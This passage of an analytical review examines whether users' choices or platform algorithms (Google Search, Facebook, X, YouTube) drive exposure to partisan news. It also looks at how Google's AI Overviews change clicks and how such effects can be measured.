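The partisan gap was largest in overall engagement, but that gap is the least useful for separating users' choices from the effects of algorithms, because overall engagement includes visits however they began. Someone might reach Breitbart by typing its name, or by clicking a link in an email or in a Facebook feed that Facebook's software arranged. Robertson and colleagues did not collect the referrer, the part of a web request that can identify the page a visitor came from. Their broad definition of a follow covers links from social media feeds and recommendations, but they report follows only from Google Search.

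The first version of the preprint attributed most engagement with unreliable news to "other factors", including direct visits to favourite sources and referrals from other platforms. The comparison shows that participants got most of their partisan news somewhere other than Google's results pages, but another algorithm could have led them to it, either another company's or another of Google's own, such as the one behind Google News.

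The direct evidence for choice is therefore the step from exposure to follows, which rests on less data than the browsing totals. The 2020 follows include 13,088 news links, or about 29 per participant. The standard deviation was about 100, so a few people clicked on a great many news links and many clicked on very few. The gap widened at this step, as one would expect if partisans were choosing, but the statistical evidence that Republicans contributed to the widening was weak.

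### A slant that everyone sees

Some critics worry instead that Google's results favour one side for everybody. The partisan gap would not reveal this, because it is the difference between the average scores of the pages that strong Republicans and strong Democrats see. If Google moved every user's results equally far to the left or right, even by a large amount, both averages would shift together and the gap would stay the same.

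The average score of all the pages can't show whether the algorithm slants results either, because a score of zero doesn't mean a page is neutral. A test would need a standard for what an unslanted page should contain, and people who disagree about politics are likely to disagree about that too. The experiment with artificial users has a similar limit, because it compared personalised results with a baseline of non-personalised ones.

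If people mostly click near the top, Google's ordering can have a large influence on what the whole country reads while doing little to separate Republicans from Democrats. Unreliable news may be an example. In the first version of the preprint, Robertson and colleagues suggested that Google's quality filters may be limiting how much of it searchers see. If so, the algorithm was having a considerable effect on everyone's results that a comparison between the parties would not reveal.

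## How was the study received, and does it hold beyond Google's list of links?

Most journalists reported the study as evidence that people, rather than Google, are responsible for their partisan news habits. Nature ran a commentary titled *People, not search-engine algorithms, choose unreliable or partisan news*, although its summary describes choice only as the more likely explanation. Scientific American made a stronger claim in its headline, *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*. Quartz wrote that people largely click on the news they seek out, wherever they find it online.

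Robertson and colleagues claimed only that algorithmic curation was not the main cause of contact with partisan news on Google Search, and the differences they measured were too small to call "bubbles".

Sixteen months earlier, Hendrix (2022) had covered the first version of the preprint, based on much the same data, under a different headline: *'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*. The article emphasised the difference between the parties and repeated the phrase "a weak filter bubble effect", which the authors later dropped.

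### What the authors, Google and outside experts said

Lazer told Stening that Google could plausibly favour the news sites people already visit, and that people might be happier if it did, "but they don't". This fits the study's results on party, but it is too strong as a general statement about familiar sites, because the artificial users in the 2020 election experiment did see more of the sites they had visited before. Wilson thought that after a decade of finding no strong personalisation by party, researchers "should probably be focusing on other kinds of problems".

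Ognyanova told Rutgers that the result "doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook", since they still show people partisan and unreliable information. The researchers similarly warn in the paper that even a few such exposures can do substantial harm. Ognyanova also told Scientific American that the study shows it is not that difficult for people to escape their bubble, but the researchers didn't test this. They found that Google offered people varied sources, but they didn't ask anyone to try reading them.

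A Google spokesperson said that the company appreciated the work and that Search is not designed to infer sensitive information such as race, religion or political affiliation. The possibility Lazer raised remains, because software can favour the sites someone visits without inferring which party they support.

Yotam Shmargad, a computational social scientist at the University of Arizona, called the combination of surveys and browsing records "groundbreaking". He also suggested that the algorithm might be biased across age groups, since people aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning links. Location or search wording could also explain that difference.

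Homa Hosseinmardi of the University of Pennsylvania considered the data valuable to policymakers, who need to know how people use an algorithm as well as how it works. Robertson gave another reason to collect data directly from users: platforms can release incomplete data, and Meta had once failed to provide half of what it promised researchers. Daniel Trielli, then about to join the University of Maryland, found it disconcerting that better behaviour by platforms would not be enough, because "we also want to be divided".

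The most important objection came from Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), he called the study well designed but denied that it challenges the idea of online echo chambers. He argued that these arise on social media from a mix of confirmation bias, information overload and algorithms built to keep people on the platform, so a study of search can't refute claims about them. He also noted that both waves of the study took place around elections, when people are unusually engaged with politics.

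He is right about the scope. A search engine responds to a request, whereas a social media feed selects content for someone who hasn't asked for anything in particular. We need evidence from feeds to determine whether users' choices outweigh the platform's curation there.

### The same argument about Facebook

Robertson and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with earlier work on Facebook's News Feed. The best-known study is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, which Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic published in Science in 2015 while working for the company. They measured how much of the political news of 10.1 million American users came from the other political side. According to Facebook's summary (2015), the other side accounted for 29.5% of the hard news that users' friends posted, 28.9% of what the feed showed them and 24.9% of what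 they clicked. The share therefore fell by 0.6 percentage points because of ranking and by another 4 because of what users chose to click.

The Facebook researchers knew what users' friends had posted, so they could compare the news before and after ranking. Robertson and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because they had no list of the pages that Google could have shown but didn't.

Critics objected mainly to treating choice and the algorithm as competing causes. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, quoted in Fortune (2015), argued that people already tend to avoid opposing views and that the feed adds to this tendency, so the fact that one effect is larger does not excuse the other. In *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan pointed out that a link at the top of the feed was about 10 to 15% more likely to get a click than the same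 link in 40th place, so the clicks partly reflected the ranking.

The sample was another weakness, because it included only the small minority of users who stated their politics on their profiles. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, complained that the journal had given this restriction far too little prominence.

Messing later accepted part of the criticism, writing in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the comparison had ignored Facebook's friend recommendations, which help determine whose posts a person can see. Tufekci's objection applies less to the Google study, because Democrats' and Republicans' search results hardly differed, so there was little difference for an algorithm to have caused. But it still applies to the wider claim that users' choices matter more than algorithms online.

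In *The rise of the social algorithm* (2015), a commentary for Science on the Facebook paper, Lazer noted that Facebook had announced three major changes to its feed well after the researchers did their analysis. Findings about any platform's algorithm, including Google's, can go out of date in this way.

### Did curation widen the gap in 2020?

Two months after the Google study, a much larger study of Facebook appeared with Lazer as second author. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users from around the 2020 election to compare the political news people could have seen in their feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. Its segregation index runs from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same news, to 1, where they see entirely different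 news.

Lazer and his colleagues reported that segregation on Facebook was high and rose at both steps, from potential to actual exposure and from exposure to engagement. So they found that the two sides grew further apart at the stage where the algorithm operated, unlike on Google. A substantial group of sources also had almost only conservative readers, with no liberal equivalent, and 97% of the links that Facebook's fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation had mainly conservative audiences.

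In Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, Lazer says earlier research had found less separation because most of it analysed web browsing instead of social media. News from Facebook's Pages and Groups was also much more segregated than news from friends, because people keep friends they disagree with but have no similar reason to follow a page they dislike.

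Messing disputes the finding about the algorithm. Segregation increases from potential to actual exposure when the researchers score whole websites, but on average the increase disappears when they score individual stories. He suggests that Facebook may rank links to sites with very mixed content, such as YouTube or Reddit, lower. These sites look moderate when scored as a whole, so when people see fewer of them, the remaining news looks more partisan even if the individual stories are no more one-sided. He acknowledges that segregation did rise slightly after ranking for stories from friends and Pages, while it fell for stories from Groups.

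His argument seems persuasive, and González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that website scores understate segregation. But his argument also complicates the case for rescoring the Google data by article. When Facebook content was scored by story, liberals and conservatives were much further apart overall, but most of the evidence that the algorithm had separated them disappeared. A larger gap between the articles that Republicans and Democrats saw on Google would therefore not, by itself, show that Google had caused it.

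### What happens when researchers change the feed

Unlike these comparisons, the experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) changed what people saw. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers, who included Lazer, worked with Meta to reduce the ranking of all posts from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 consenting users. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

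The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes that the researchers had specified in advance, including ideological extremity and dislike of the other party. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users did engage less with like-minded content in total, but they engaged with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw. Curation therefore affected engagement, but users' own choices partly offset the reduction in like-minded content.

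This doesn't rule out political effects from feeds, because the researchers reduced like-minded posts of every kind, including nonpolitical ones, and most of what replaced them came from neutral sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, targeted only posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 consenting X users. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party, and seeing such posts made them immediately sadder and angrier.

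Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's algorithm without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one showing only posts from accounts they followed, assigned at random. The final sample was 4,965 people, about three quarters of whom had already been using the algorithmic feed.

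Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm differed from those who stayed put in several ways:

| Outcome | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 |
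| Held a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | -7.4 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that users had chosen to follow conservative activists the algorithm introduced them to, and kept following them on the chronological feed. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as an earlier one on Facebook and Instagram did, can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

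These effects were modest, at about 0.12 standard deviations for all the policy and news questions combined, and neither party identification nor dislike of the other party changed. But the way they arose is a problem for any study that compares choice with curation over a single period. Someone who looked only at these users' later habits would see people choosing to read conservative activists, with no sign that an algorithm had introduced them to those activists. Likewise, some people in the Google study who went directly to partisan sites may have first found them through a recommendation years earlier, though the records cannot show how often this happened.

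The evidence on YouTube, which Google owns, is more mixed. According to *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), some researchers have found that YouTube's recommendations pull users away from extreme content, while others have found that they show partisan users videos that suit their politics. Most of these studies used artificial accounts that only watched videos, so they missed anything Google might learn from people's visits to news sites that use its services.

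### When the results page answers the question

Google's results page has also changed since 2020. In 2024 the company introduced AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model generates from web pages. They usually appear above the links. Estimates of how often people see them vary widely.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used a month of browsing records from 900 American adults. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to record volunteers' results pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran trending searches themselves in browsers with no history.

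| Study | Period | Searches | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | March 2025 | 68,879, from its panel | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January to February 2026 | 70,132, from 770 volunteers | About 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | 13.7% |

The last figure is low largely because about half of the trending searches were about sport and three quarters were no longer than three words. Google showed summaries for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions, compared with 9.5% of the rest. Across all political searches the rate was 7.5%, in line with Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. The traditional list of links may therefore still matter more for political news than for most other subjects, at least when people type a name or a few keywords.

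People click less when a summary appears. In Pew's data, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time. Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. Pew's method does have a weakness, because Pew did not record the pages its panel saw. It ran the searches again in April, when some of the summaries may have changed.

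The kinds of search that produce summaries might lead to fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data and found that the difference in clicks remained after they controlled for the length and form of the search and for differences between people. They still could not say that the summaries caused it.

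Agarwal and Sen could measure how the summaries affected clicks because they randomly assigned people to see them or not. Their browser extension left Google unchanged for 396 volunteers and removed the summaries for 374 others, moving the remaining results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. They clicked on no ordinary results in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for the other group. On searches that produced no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected. In a later analysis, Agarwal and Sen estimated that the summaries reduced clicks by 39.8%. Hiding the summaries made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches.

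The 2023 study's categories of exposure and follows both count links, so they do not fit a written answer well. If someone asks whether voter identification laws reduce fraud, Google's answer might cite one conservative site and one liberal site. The average partisan audience score of the two sources could be zero even if every sentence came from the conservative one. Xu and colleagues also found that the cited pages did not support 11% of 98,020 separate claims in the summaries. Nearly 30% of the cited sites were missing from the ordinary first-page results, so a program that collected only those results would miss them. On a phone, the sources may be hidden until the user taps a button.

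A missing click also means something different now. Someone who reads the answer and leaves has taken in information, but the 2023 method would record no follow. Search engineers call this "good abandonment". In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, conclude that clicks alone can't show whether a search succeeded.

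In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's archive in the autumn of 2024. Some of them got AI answers above the usual results. The researchers measured how many readers encountered the topics that were most widely read in the control group. Counting only the articles people opened, the figure was 36.9% without AI answers and 35.1% with them. When the researchers also counted the answers, the second figure rose to 55.4%. AI search therefore left readers with slightly less in common when only opened articles were counted, but considerably more when the answers were included.

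Lee and colleagues counted every displayed answer as read and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. They measured topics rather than political slant, and only within one newspaper's archive, so their result can't show whether Google's summaries bring Republicans and Democrats closer together.

Agarwal and Sen's extension comes closest to repeating the 2023 design on the new results page, since it recorded the links that real people saw, the position of any summary and every click. But they studied traffic to websites and did not compare the parties. They found some evidence that summaries replaced more clicks among older users. In the 2023 study, older people's clicks leaned further right, so summaries could reduce clicks to right-leaning sites more than clicks to left-leaning ones, even if people's reading preferences stayed the same.
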